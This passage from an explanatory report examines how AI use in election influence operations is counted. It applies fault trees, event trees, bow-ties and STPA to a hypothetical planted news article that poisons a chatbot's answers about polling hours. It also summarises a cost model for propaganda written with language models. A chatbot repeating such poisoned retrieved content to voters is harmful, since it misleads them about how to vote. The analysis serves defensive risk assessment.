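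The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Zurich, published a broader count in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025). The report lists 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, with at least one in 80 per cent of them. Foreign actors produced 20 per cent of the incidents, and candidates and parties produced 25 per cent. But 46 per cent had no known source, so the foreign share could be between 20 and 66 per cent.

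IPIE's press release, *Global trend of widespread role of GenAI in national elections in 2024* (2025), presents the 215 incidents as evidence of wide adoption. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* describes the total as "just 215" and much lower than expected. The two readings are compatible, because AI can be used in most countries with an average of only about four reported incidents in each. However, CIVICUS also calls all 215 incidents deepfake disinformation. IPIE included every reported political use of generative AI and found that 69 per cent were described as harmful.

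*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement Around the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) found 231 confirmed deepfakes in the United States. This is more than IPIE found in 50 countries, largely because the two teams counted different things.

| Collection | Where and when | What counts as one case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan, using WIRED's tracker | Worldwide, 2024 | A known use of generative AI in political content | 78 |
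| IPIE | 50 countries, 2024 | A political use of generative AI that the media reported | 215 |
| Postiglione and colleagues | United States, May to December 2024 | A confirmed deepfake image, video or audio clip on social media | 231 |
| Alan Turing Institute | UK general election, 2024 | A viral case of AI disinformation or a viral deepfake | 16 |
| Alan Turing Institute | French and European Parliament elections, 2024 | The same | 11 |

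Estimates of how many elections involved AI vary just as much. In May 2024 the Turing Institute found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, or 17 per cent, as TechInformed reported. A Catalan observatory found malicious use in almost half of the world's countries from 2023 onwards, according to Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries*. IPIE's figure is 80 per cent. AI use spread between these studies, but "interference" is also a much narrower category than "any political use". The number of elections also depends on which ones qualify. International IDEA's *Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections* counts 74 national elections in 2024, while IPIE counted only competitive ones.

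### Why the denominator matters

The number of AI-assisted operations that investigators find, $C$, is a product of three quantities:

$$C = N \times a \times d$$

Here $N$ is the total number of influence operations, $a$ is the share that use AI, and $d$ is the chance that investigators find an AI-assisted operation and recognise that it used AI. Only $C$ appears in most headlines, and a rise in any of the three can raise it.

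Suppose for simplicity that investigators find everything, so that $d = 1$. They count 20 AI-assisted operations last year and 30 this year.

| | Last year | This year, if the total is flat | This year, if the total doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AI-assisted | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Without AI | 80 | 70 | 170 |
| Share using AI | 20% | 30% | 15% |

If the total is flat, operators are switching to AI. If it has doubled, AI explains very little of the growth, since 90 of the 100 additional influence operations didn't use it. In the first case, an election authority might press AI companies to catch more operators. In the second, it would do better to look for whatever else has made influence operations so attractive. Either way, it has 30 AI-assisted operations to deal with, so the raw count still matters for staffing.

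### The EU's count for 2025

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, publishes one of the few counts that also give the total number of incidents detected. Its fourth report on foreign information manipulation (EEAS, 2026) lists 540 incidents that the EEAS detected in 2025, of which 147, or 27 per cent, involved AI. An incident counts as involving AI if somebody used AI tools to produce or distribute content. This includes a cloned voice in a fake news report, but also a machine-translated article or a logo from an image generator.

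The EEAS counts incidents, but people often repeat the figure as one in four "operations", as Mako (2026) does in *Why Europe's Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won't Stop Russia's Next Move*. An incident is a single deceptive action that may belong to a much longer campaign, so the two percentages can differ widely. For example, if only one of ten operations uses AI and it accounts for 27 of every 100 incidents, AI features in 27 per cent of incidents but 10 per cent of operations.

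The count of AI incidents rose from 41 in 2024 to 147 in 2025. The total hardly grew from the 505 incidents in the previous EEAS report, so the AI share rose from about 8 per cent to 27 per cent. This resembles the flat column in the table above. Better detection may explain some of the rise, but it could explain all of it only if analysts had become more than three times as good at recognising AI within a year. A real increase seems much more likely. However, two annual figures can't support the claim in the report's foreword that AI use has grown "exponentially".

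Analysts still miss some AI use. They confirmed AI use in one network linked to Chinese state media partly because the operators had left image prompts in file names and AI error messages on the websites. More careful operators would have left less evidence. In another Chinese network, the EEAS saw signs of automation but no clear evidence that language models did the translating. The 27 per cent figure may therefore be too low, even for the incidents in the sample.

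About 88 per cent of the posts and other items the EEAS recorded came from X, partly because X's data are easier to get than other platforms'. The EEAS doesn't monitor every region or language, and warns that its data are not representative. It also reports that much of the AI material was of poor quality and attracted little genuine engagement, although content from Storm-1516, a Russia-aligned network, typically drew between 5,000 and 4 million views.

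People repeating the figure can easily confuse the total number of incidents with the number that involved AI. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU's Information Space* (2026) described all 540 incidents in the report as involving AI, almost four times the real number.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

A low count of AI content can reveal little about its reach. In the Dutch election of October 2025, researchers found relatively little AI content, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as standard political content (Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 2026). That figure describes the most successful posts, so it doesn't show that deepfakes generally do better. For other elections that year, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes AI-enabled scams, attempts to reduce turnout,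 and attacks that feed false material to chatbots. A tracker built to collect fake videos of candidates could easily miss the attacks on chatbots.

The count for the 2026 US midterm elections was much larger, and this one covered openly broadcast advertisements. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with $19.7 million spent on them (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). By September it had found 164, with almost $80 million spent (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). On the last weekend before the vote, the total was close to 300 ads and over $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

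The project changed how it found ads. In May it relied mostly on news reports and on-screen disclaimers, because its staff had only just begun to check ads for AI themselves. By September, staff checks were an established way of adding ads to the list. Over the same months, the share of listed ads with a disclaimer fell from 48 to 31 per cent. This may be because staff began finding unlabelled ads that the earlier method missed, rather than because campaigns became less honest.

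Spending on the listed AI ads grew more than ninefold between May and November. In May, the $19.7 million spent on them was about 1 per cent of the nearly $2 billion spent on congressional and gubernatorial races. By 28 October, they made up about 1.6 per cent of all political advertising, which had reached $11.4 billion according to TheWrap's *Political Ad Spending Nears $12 Billion*. The comparison is rough because the two totals cover different races, but most of the increase came from campaigns spending more overall as the election approached.

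Spending on AI-generated ads has grown since the previous election. The project's co-director, Erika Fowler, told CNA that it was about $50,000 in 2024. Even if the project had missed 99 per cent of such ads that year, spending would still have grown nearly fortyfold.

NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Their losses are weak evidence that the ads failed, because Republicans did badly across the country and nobody knows how the same candidates would have done with ordinary ads.

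Covert activity in the midterms looks much larger when analysts count posts than when they count views. Cyabra, which sells social media monitoring, examined about 274,000 posts on six races between 31 August and 19 October. It judged one post in nine to be inauthentic, but real users received 99.8 per cent of all views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. Cyabra was looking for fake accounts of every kind, including ones people ran by hand, so neither figure measures the use of AI.

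### How incident databases gather entries

Election trackers usually stop after the vote. Incident databases are permanent and cover AI harms of every kind, which makes them tempting to use for measuring trends. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, takes reports from the public, most of them links to news stories. Editors check each report and group those about the same event under one number. In the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, software collects news articles in bulk, uses AI models to pick out those that describe a harm or a near miss, and merges articles about the same event.

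How cases are grouped can alone change the total greatly. The AI Incident Database has a single entry, number 674, for reports surveying manipulated media in the 2024 elections across more than 50 countries. Under WIRED's rule, one set of AI-generated ads aimed at all 27 EU members would have counted as 27 cases.

Both databases also depend on what journalists choose to cover. In 2024 some newsrooms assigned staff to cover AI in elections. The news site Rest of World set out to track "the most noteworthy incidents", as quoted in beSpacific's *2024 Election Trackers*. As AI images become ordinary, editors lose interest in them. Suppose campaigns and operators used AI 1,000 times in one election year and 3,000 times two years later. If newspapers reported 10 per cent of the uses in the first year and 2 per cent in the later one, a database would show a fall from 100 cases to 60 while actual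 use tripled.

Language also affects which incidents are counted. The OECD monitor began with English-language articles, so a fake robocall in New Hampshire was almost certain to be included, while a cloned voice in a Bengali chat group might be included only if an English-language paper reported it. A rise in recorded incidents for Bangladesh could mean more deepfakes or just more coverage in English.

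Reporting rules also affect the counts. According to NHPR, about 30 US states have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, but only some require a disclaimer. Researchers who search for disclaimers will find more AI ads in the states that require them, even if campaigns elsewhere use AI just as much. For the same reason, when a government starts requiring AI incidents to be reported, the count will probably jump in the first year. An analyst who wants to measure a trend should fix the sample in advance, for instance by checking the same 500 candidates' pages and the same 200 public groups at every election.

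### Whether the fear was overstated

Those who think the fear was overstated can point to low counts in 2024, low engagement in the EEAS data and a quiet American election in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is that people seek out false stories that fit what they already believe, so a larger supply mostly competes for the same audience. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation, based on interviews with people who make political content and people who try to counter it. It classifies uses of AI by whether they are obvious or hidden, and by whether the content promotes somebody or attacks them. Influencers and political consultants mostly kept to obvious or promotional uses, because a hidden attack could bring lawsuits and ruin their reputations. This is convincing for domestic consultants, but a foreign contractor working through fake accounts has much less to lose.

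Critics reply that the counts leave out the uses that matter most. Trackers contain many fake videos and voices, which people notice and report, but text from a good language model looks like any other text. Few researchers can see private chats. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot measure. Mako argues that the EEAS share doesn't reflect the move to AI agents that run personas and adapt to each target. Under the EEAS's definitions, an agent that talks to 5,000 voters could well count as one incident, the same as a fake cartoon.

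Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) partly supports both sides. It reports that experts had expected AI to make influence operations more sophisticated, but that so far AI has made production faster and larger in scale.

Some of the disagreement could be settled by measuring how much the trackers miss. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. With two lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases that have $m$ cases in common, the estimated total is

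$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

WIRED's tracker had 78 cases, and Kapoor and Narayanan mention a list of 133 by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. If 60 cases were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 173, and the trackers would have found most of them. If only 20 were on both, the estimate would be about 519. The method assumes that the lists are independent, which they probably aren't. Famous cases end up on every list, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. *The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) already combines two trackers of the 2024 elections, so the overlap should be easy to count.

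Comparing lists can't reveal kinds of content that no tracker can detect. For undetected text, platforms could give researchers a random sample of the political posts people viewed, with data on the accounts that posted them. For private chats, a few thousand voters could agree to share the messages they receive from strangers during a campaign. The fear would look overstated if covert AI accounts sent 1 message in 10,000, but if they sent 1 in 50, the public counts would have missed most of the problem.

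Claims about trust are harder to test because both sides expect trust to fall. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarm about AI could reduce trust in democracy. To separate the effect of fakes from the effect of warnings about them, a survey would have to follow the same people over several years, record how many of each they had seen, and check whether they still believed genuine videos. The critics would be right about the cause if disbelief in genuine videos grew mainly among people who had seen many fakes, but the warnings would be part of the cause if it grew just as much among people who had seen only warnings.

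An easier check is to recount the cases from earlier elections. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms may come to light only much later. Investigators could return to the 2024 elections in 2028 and see how many cases they can add. Finding only a handful would make the low counts for 2026 more credible, while a doubled total would mean that the 2026 count was probably far too low as well.

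## Risk registers and causal diagrams

Many governments use a risk register to compare risks as different as election interference, floods and power cuts, because counts of past cases aren't enough to weigh one against another. A register is a list of things that could go wrong, with scores for the likelihood and impact of each. It is the simplest structured form of risk analysis. It doesn't show how a harm would come about, so analysts also draw causal diagrams, which trace the steps.

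### How the UK scores its risks

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 95 risks, from pandemics to attacks on satellites. For each one, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

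Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two years if it would be a deliberate act. They place the result in one of five bands: below 0.2 per cent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5, 5 to 25, and above 25 per cent. For floods they can use weather records and models. For deliberate attacks, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, they assess the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three into one percentage. A new language model mainly raises the attacker's capability, but a chatbot that answers voters' questions from the open web also raises the target's vulnerability, which is easier to overlook.

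Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and depends on seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The list does not include harm to the fairness of elections. Officials could count a disputed result under public behaviour, which includes public outrage, but an operation that misled voters without anyone noticing would cause no outrage and so would not be counted there.

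Interference in democratic processes is one of seven new risks in the 2026 edition of the UK's National Risk Register. The entry, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, covers attacks on election infrastructure, "deterioration of the online information space", intimidation of candidates or voters, the theft and leaking of sensitive information, and foreign involvement in any of these. A false chatbot answer would come under the online information space. A single entry for so many threats is of limited use to an election authority, which needs different defences against a stolen email archive and a fake news site.

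The two-year window could also lead officials to rate an attack on a general election as unlikely simply because there might be no general election in that period. When the register came out, the UK didn't have to hold another one until August 2029.

The government handles AI itself separately, as a "chronic" risk that does damage gradually over many years. The officials responsible for each sudden risk must show how chronic risks such as AI make that risk worse. Neither list includes the steps by which a false answer reaches a voter.

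### What a risk matrix hides

The register plots its risks on a matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. The 2026 matrix has 25 cells for 95 risks, so risks have to share cells, and one cell holds eleven. Another holds heatwaves, three kinds of flood and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. These risks have the same scores for likelihood and impact, but an official would hardly prepare for them in the same way or spend the same amount on each.

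The bands are also wide enough to group a risk of 6 per cent with one of 24 per cent, yet they separate risks of 4.9 and 5.1 per cent. The labels add to the confusion. The government's guide calls the band of 5 to 25 per cent "high", and BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from a professional body for business continuity, describes a pandemic as having a high likelihood. Infosecurity Magazine reports the same band as "highly unlikely" for a cyberattack on data centres. Both labels make sense, because a risk can be high compared with others in the register and still be improbable. The Cabinet Office explained in 2023 that the top band starts at only 25 per cent because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely.

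Plotting a risk at a single position on a matrix hides some of the uncertainty about it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government puts the likelihood of a mass digital outage anywhere from 1 per cent to over 25 per cent, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. That range covers nine of the 25 cells, but the summary matrix shows the risk in one. In the 2023 edition, the pages on individual risks did show the uncertainty, as lines extending from each dot. That edition also grouped some sensitive risks and plotted each group at its average score. If a group combined a rare, catastrophic risk with a frequent, minor one, the average would fall near the middle of the grid and misrepresent both.

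Comparing the two windows causes another problem. A 12 per cent chance of an attack within two years, if the threat stays constant, is about a 27 per cent chance within five:

$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^{5/2} \approx 0.27$$

The attack would therefore sit one band lower than a storm that was exactly as frequent.

A matrix also leaves out dependence, the way one event changes the chance or severity of another. If two risks each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of both is 1 per cent if they are unrelated and 10 per cent if they always happen together. The matrix shows each risk in the same place in both cases. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, rated each cyber threat to elections separately, then warned that several tactics used together would probably do more damage. For example, when hackers steal real documents, an influence operation can use them to make its false claims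 more believable.

### A fault tree for one false answer

As an example for a causal diagram, suppose that a foreign agency sets up a fake local news site on the Monday before polling day, much as the Pravda network has done to influence chatbots. One article claims that a town's polling stations will close at 8 p.m. because of staff shortages, when they will actually close at 10 p.m. A resident who planned to vote at 9 p.m. asks a chatbot for the closing time, is told 8 p.m. and stays at home.

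*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reviews the techniques that safety engineers use for problems like this. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with the harm, known as the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An "and" gate joins causes that must all be present, and an "or" gate joins alternatives.

Here the top event $T$ is a voter losing a vote because of the chatbot's answer. The chatbot must repeat the false time without a caveat ($C$) and the voter must act on it ($V$). The claim must also have reached the chatbot, through a web search ($S$), through the data used to train the model ($M$), or because the voter pasted the article into the chat and asked for a summary ($P$):

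$$T = (S \text{ or } M \text{ or } P) \text{ and } C \text{ and } V$$

Developers collect training data long before they release a model, so the training route looks impossible within a week. It becomes possible if the agency starts a year early with a more general claim, such as "polls always close at eight in local elections". An analyst who started from Monday's article would probably miss this option.

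The tree also shows the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the top event. The three sets are $\{S, C, V\}$, $\{M, C, V\}$ and $\{P, C, V\}$. Removing the fake site from the search index prevents only the first combination. Making the chatbot always check voting times against the official source prevents all three, because $C$ is in every set. Showing such shared causes is the main advantage of a fault tree over a list of threats, which might lead the authority to put all its resources into fixing search results.

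The gates in a fault tree need to be combined carefully. Touzet and colleagues sketch a tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, in which AI produces convincing fakes "and" human oversight fails to detect them "or" targeted messages deliver them to persuadable voters "or" recommendation algorithms amplify them. Under the usual rules of logic, amplification alone would be enough to destabilise the election, even with no fakes to amplify. Touzet and colleagues presumably meant that some form of delivery must accompany the fakes, and brackets would have made this clear. The tree is only a brief illustration in a table, but an election authority that copied it would get the wrong cut sets.

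A fault tree covers only the harm at its top. If the developer responds to the fake article by making the chatbot refuse every question about voting, people who would have received the right time no longer get it. The analyst would need a second tree to find that harm.

### An event tree from the planted article

An event tree runs forward from an initiating event, here the publication of the article. At each step the analyst asks a yes-or-no question. Does the search index include the article? Does the chatbot retrieve it when a voter asks about closing times? Does the chatbot repeat the claim without a caveat? Does the voter act on it? The probabilities below are invented to show the method.

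| Where the path ends | Calculation | Per million relevant queries |
|---|---|---|
| The index doesn't include the article | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| Indexed, but the chatbot doesn't retrieve it | 0.5 × 0.9 | 450,000 |
| Retrieved, but the chatbot rejects the claim or adds a caveat | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 | 35,000 |
| Repeated without a caveat, but the voter doesn't act on it | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.95 | 14,250 |
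| The voter acts on it | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.05 | 750 |

The probability of the harm is 0.00075 per query, or 750 in a million. The tree also shows the outcomes that stop short of the harm, which the fault tree leaves out. For every voter who stays at home, another 19 get the false time and vote anyway. The chatbot has still misinformed them about an election, which damages information integrity.

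Errors multiply along the path. If each of the four estimates is twice too high, the product is $2^4 = 16$ times too high, and the true figure is about 47 per million. If each is twice too low, the true figure is 12,000 per million. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but someone who is generally alarmed or generally relaxed about chatbots will probably err in the same direction on all four estimates.

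The average of 750 is also misleading because indexing happens once for the article, while the other steps happen again with each query. If the article is left out of the index, nobody is misled by this route, and if it is included, the figure is 1,500 per million. The authority would therefore see either no lost votes or twice the average.

Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependence between steps. In the chatbot example, each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A developer might measure the 0.3 on well-covered subjects, where the chatbot finds several good sources that contradict the false one. But the chatbot is most likely to retrieve the fake article in a data void, where it might repeat the claim 60 per cent of the time, which would double the result.

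Existing chatbot tests don't fit neatly into the tree either. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated about a third of the Pravda network's claims, but it measured their final answers. A claim could have come from a search or from training, so the result can't simply replace the 0.3.

Attackers also adapt. An agency whose article doesn't appear in search results can publish it again on another site. If each copy has an independent 50 per cent chance of being indexed, five copies give a 97 per cent chance that at least one is, which raises the result to about 1,450 per million. An ordinary event tree has no branch for repeated attempts. Engineers developed these diagrams for valves and pumps, which don't adapt.

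### Placing defences on a bow-tie

A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees around one critical event. Causes are on the left, consequences are on the right, and the analyst draws barriers across the lines connecting them to the event. In this case, the critical event is the chatbot giving a voter the false time without a caveat. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent it, and those on the right limit the damage if it happens.

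Measures for the left side of the diagram are easy to find. The election authority can publish polling hours on a page that software can read easily. The search company can rank week-old news sites lower for questions about voting. The developer can make the chatbot check the official page before it answers. It can also plant harmless test articles before the campaign to see whether the check works.

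The right side of the bow-tie is harder to fill. The chatbot gave its answer in a private conversation, so the authority doesn't know who received it, whereas a newspaper that printed the wrong time could run a correction for its readers in the next edition. The developer could search its records for similar answers and show a correction to the users who received them when they next open the app, but it would have to build the tool before the election. Otherwise the main recovery measure is a broadcast announcement. A fault tree stops at the harm and wouldn't reveal this gap. An event tree could include recovery, but only if the analyst thought to add it, whereas half of a bow-tie is set aside for it.

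A bow-tie diagram can also make defences look stronger than they are. Suppose the chatbot checks the authority's website before answering, and the authority posts its corrections on the same website. The diagram shows one barrier on each side, but both fail if the site crashes. If the barriers relied on two systems that failed independently, each 5 per cent of the time, both would be down 0.25 per cent of the time. With one shared website that fails 5 per cent of the time, the figure is 5 per cent, 20 times as high. Writing what each barrier relies on beneath it would reveal the shared dependency, and takes only a few minutes.

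### When every part works as designed

Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the idea that a system can cause harm even when none of its parts has failed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for complex systems in which software and people control each other. The analyst names the losses to avoid, then draws the system as a set of control loops. Each loop has a controller that makes decisions, something it controls, and feedback about the results.

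For each decision, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe. A controller can fail to act when it needs to, act when doing so causes harm, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long. Finally, the analyst asks why a sensible controller would make an unsafe decision, given what it knows at the time. The table applies these questions to the false closing time.

| Controller | Decision | When it becomes unsafe | Why the controller might make it |
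|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot developer | Let the chatbot answer voting questions from the open web | The only page on the subject is a few hours old and comes from an unknown site | The developer tracks how often users get an answer, but not whether answers about elections are right |
| Search index | Rank new pages above old ones | The official page is old because the polling hours never changed | New pages are usually more useful, and nothing marks the official page as authoritative |
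| Social media platform | Remove posts that link to the article without warning anyone else | The chatbot is still using the article | The platform treats the case as closed once the posts are gone |
| Election authority | Deny the claim only in a radio interview | The fake article remains the only written source | Staff see questions from journalists but not the chatbot's answers |

The search index most clearly shows how this technique differs from the others. Its ranking rule works as intended and is good for most searches, so a fault tree built from failures would probably leave it out. The four rows also have a common cause. The election authority knows the right closing time but doesn't see the chatbot's answers, and the developer could see the answers but doesn't know that they are wrong. A phone line between them would be a cheap way to share this information, provided that it was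 staffed on polling day.

In an example from Touzet and colleagues, set inside an AI company, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a laboratory protocol, and the human who could overrule it acts too late. A single company runs both of those controls, whereas the decisions in the election example are made by four organisations, none of which is in charge of the others. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on where to draw the boundary of a system assembled from several suppliers' parts, and no standard way to list who is responsible where those parts meet. A developer that applied STPA only to its own model would leave out the index, and would therefore miss the second row of the table.

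STPA produces long lists of cases to check. Four controllers with five decisions each, and four ways for each decision to be unsafe, make 80 cases. The method gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show which cases matter most. Attackers also need a separate analysis, because a foreign agency isn't a controller trying to keep the system safe. The analyst has to ask which feedback channels the agency could fake.

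### Choosing a technique

An election authority probably lacks the resources to do all of this for every threat, and it will find few precedents to copy. Safety engineers have a large literature on hazard analysis, but Ziosi and colleagues describe its application to frontier AI as "comparatively limited". The international standard IEC 31010 gives general advice on choosing risk assessment techniques. Existing standards for AI risk mostly deal with systems built for one narrow task.

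Touzet and colleagues want analysts to build scenarios they can later quantify, because decision-makers have to compare risks and choose where to spend money. But a team may then drop whatever it can't quantify. The missing phone line has no obvious probability, but it may be the cheapest problem to fix. For a chatbot that depends on several companies, it seems better to begin with STPA and then use an event tree to rank the problems that affect one of its branches. The index's preference for new pages, for example, affects the 0.1 for retrieval, and the developer can test how much. A bow-tie is probably the best diagram to take to a meeting of the four organisations, because each can find its own barriers on a single page.

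The event tree can also help with the register, but officials must first convert its rate per query into the chance that a defined scenario happens within two years. Suppose they define the worst case as 1,000 lost votes. If 2,000 people in the town ask the chatbot about closing times, the tree gives an average of only 1.5 lost votes. A false claim about the whole country would reach many more people, but newspapers and official sites would contradict it within hours, and the chatbot would have many good sources to draw on.

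To reach 1,000 lost votes with local claims, the agency would need a separate article for each of about 670 towns. The search company might recognise the sites as one network and remove them all together. Writing the articles would no longer be much of an obstacle, because a language model could produce 670 local news stories in an afternoon, while one person would need months.

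## Probabilistic models and expert estimates

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) works out when the wages a propagandist saves by using a language model exceed the cost of checking its output. At the time, some experts expected language models to make propaganda much cheaper. Others thought human writers cost so little that operators would gain nothing from a model that needed supervision.

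### The price of a propaganda post

Musser compared two ways of producing short social media posts. In one, staff write every post. In the other, a language model writes drafts and staff throw away the bad ones. The second is cheaper when

$$\left(\frac{w}{aL} + IC\right)\frac{1}{p} < \frac{w}{L}$$

Here $w$ is the hourly wage and $L$ is the number of posts a worker writes per hour, so the right-hand side is the cost of a human-written post. On the left, $a$ is how many times faster a worker can review a draft than write a post, $IC$ is the cost of running the model for one draft, and $p$ is the share of drafts good enough to use. Dividing by $p$ adds the cost of the drafts that staff reject.

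Figures for wages and output came from press reports about Russian operations. For example, a reporter who passed a job interview at the group Cyber Front Z learned that staff had to write 200 comments a shift for $1.41 to $2.78 an hour. Across all the reports, pay ranged up to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average of about 44 cents a post. Nobody had timed propagandists reviewing AI drafts, so Musser borrowed a range from studies of programmers using AI coding tools and assumed that reviewing was 2 to 10 times as fast as writing.

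Suppose a human-written post costs 44 cents, reviewing is five times as fast as writing, and the model costs 1 cent a draft. Reviewing a draft then costs 8.8 cents, so each draft costs 9.8 cents in total. If half the drafts are usable, a usable post costs 9.8 / 0.5, or about 20 cents, less than half the cost of a human-written one. The model saves money as long as the usable share is above 9.8 / 44, or about 22%.

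Musser did not know the true values, so he used a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing 10,000 random combinations from the ranges and calculating the break-even point for each. On average, the model became worthwhile when 25 per cent of its drafts were usable, and 95 per cent of the results lay between 12 and 51 per cent. Nearly all of that spread came from uncertainty about how fast people review drafts. With 75 per cent of drafts usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million, with a 95 per cent range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. From the size of Twitter's data files, Musser estimated that accounts linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each already posted more than ten million tweets.

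### Why monitoring has a weak effect

AI companies can look for propagandists among their users and close their accounts. Musser assumed that an operator would lose between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time with each closure. If the only alternative were writing by hand, operators would keep using a model with 75 per cent usable output until the company detected misuse in about 4 per cent of drafts.

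Monitoring works much less well when operators can download an open model, because it can never cost them more than the difference between the two models. Suppose 75 per cent of the monitored model's drafts are usable and 70 per cent of the open model's. At 9.8 cents a draft, switching adds

$$\frac{9.8}{0.70} - \frac{9.8}{0.75} \approx 0.93 \text{ cents per post}$$

That is about $93,000 over ten million posts, compared with $3.1 million for going back to human writers. Musser's own figure for this pair of models is $740,000, with a range that reaches $3 million. It is hard to see how the range goes that high, because even the most expensive combination of his assumptions gives only about $930,000 under his formula. With either figure, monitoring costs operators much less once they have a good substitute. Today's substitutes are only a few months behind the best models.

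Musser also found that states had little reason to train a propaganda model secretly. Training one would cost $4.6 million, compared with $600 to adapt an open model, so training would be cheaper overall only for campaigns of more than about 410 million posts.

### What cheaper models and agents change

The price of running a model of a given quality has fallen a lot since Musser collected his prices in June 2023, but this barely affects the result because most of the cost is human reviewing. Even if running the model were free, the break-even share in the example would fall only from 0.22 to 0.20. Better models matter more because more of their drafts are usable. If every draft were usable, a post would cost 9.8 cents, and nine-tenths of that would still be wages.

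AI agents matter even more, because staff no longer have to read every draft. If they check one post in 20, reviewing costs less than half a cent per post, and the 1 cent for the model becomes the larger expense. The price of computing then matters, especially for an operation that holds conversations. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and a conversation of 20,000 tokens would have cost $1.20 at the GPT-4 price Musser used. At a hundredth of that price it costs 1.2 cents, so an operator could talk to a million voters for about $12,000.

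Musser left out the cost of maintaining a network of fake accounts, which he warned can exceed the cost of writing the posts. Agents may also reduce this cost. The operators behind the data-centre campaign that OpenAI reported in June 2026 were already using ChatGPT to write code for automatic logins.

However, the model covers the cost of content and not its influence. An operation could cut its costs by 70 per cent and still reach nobody. Lower costs also do not guarantee more propaganda. Musser pointed out that some propagandists are officials whose departments may gain status from having a large staff, and that operators find it very hard to tell whether their work changes anyone's mind. The model helps to estimate how many operations someone might attempt, but an election authority also needs to know how many would succeed and how much harm they would do.

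### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published a method for estimating the whole chain from a model to a harm. They work at SaferAI, a French non-profit, as do most of Touzet and colleagues, who argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model and not its output. For each scenario, the expected harm in a year is

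$$\text{risk} = A \times k \times P \times H$$

where $A$ is the number of actors, $k$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $H$ is the harm from a success. The first two together give the frequency of attempts. Analysts usually split $P$ into a chain of steps, as in an event tree.

The first of the method's six steps is to choose the scenarios. Murray and colleagues describe each cyberattack by its actor, target and type, which gave 560 combinations. They kept those familiar from past attacks, dropped implausible ones such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence system, and added a few new ideas. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks.

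Analysts then divide each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate. Smaller pieces are easier to estimate, but experts may imagine the attack happening in different ways, and their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen.

The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk from the same attackers without AI. Murray and colleagues used incident reports and past frequencies, and asked specialists to review the figures. As a test, they altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of data.

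The analysts then choose indicators of what an AI model can do. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and anyone can run them again on a new model. They think uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI, give fuller evidence. But these studies are expensive, and their results go out of date when a better model appears.

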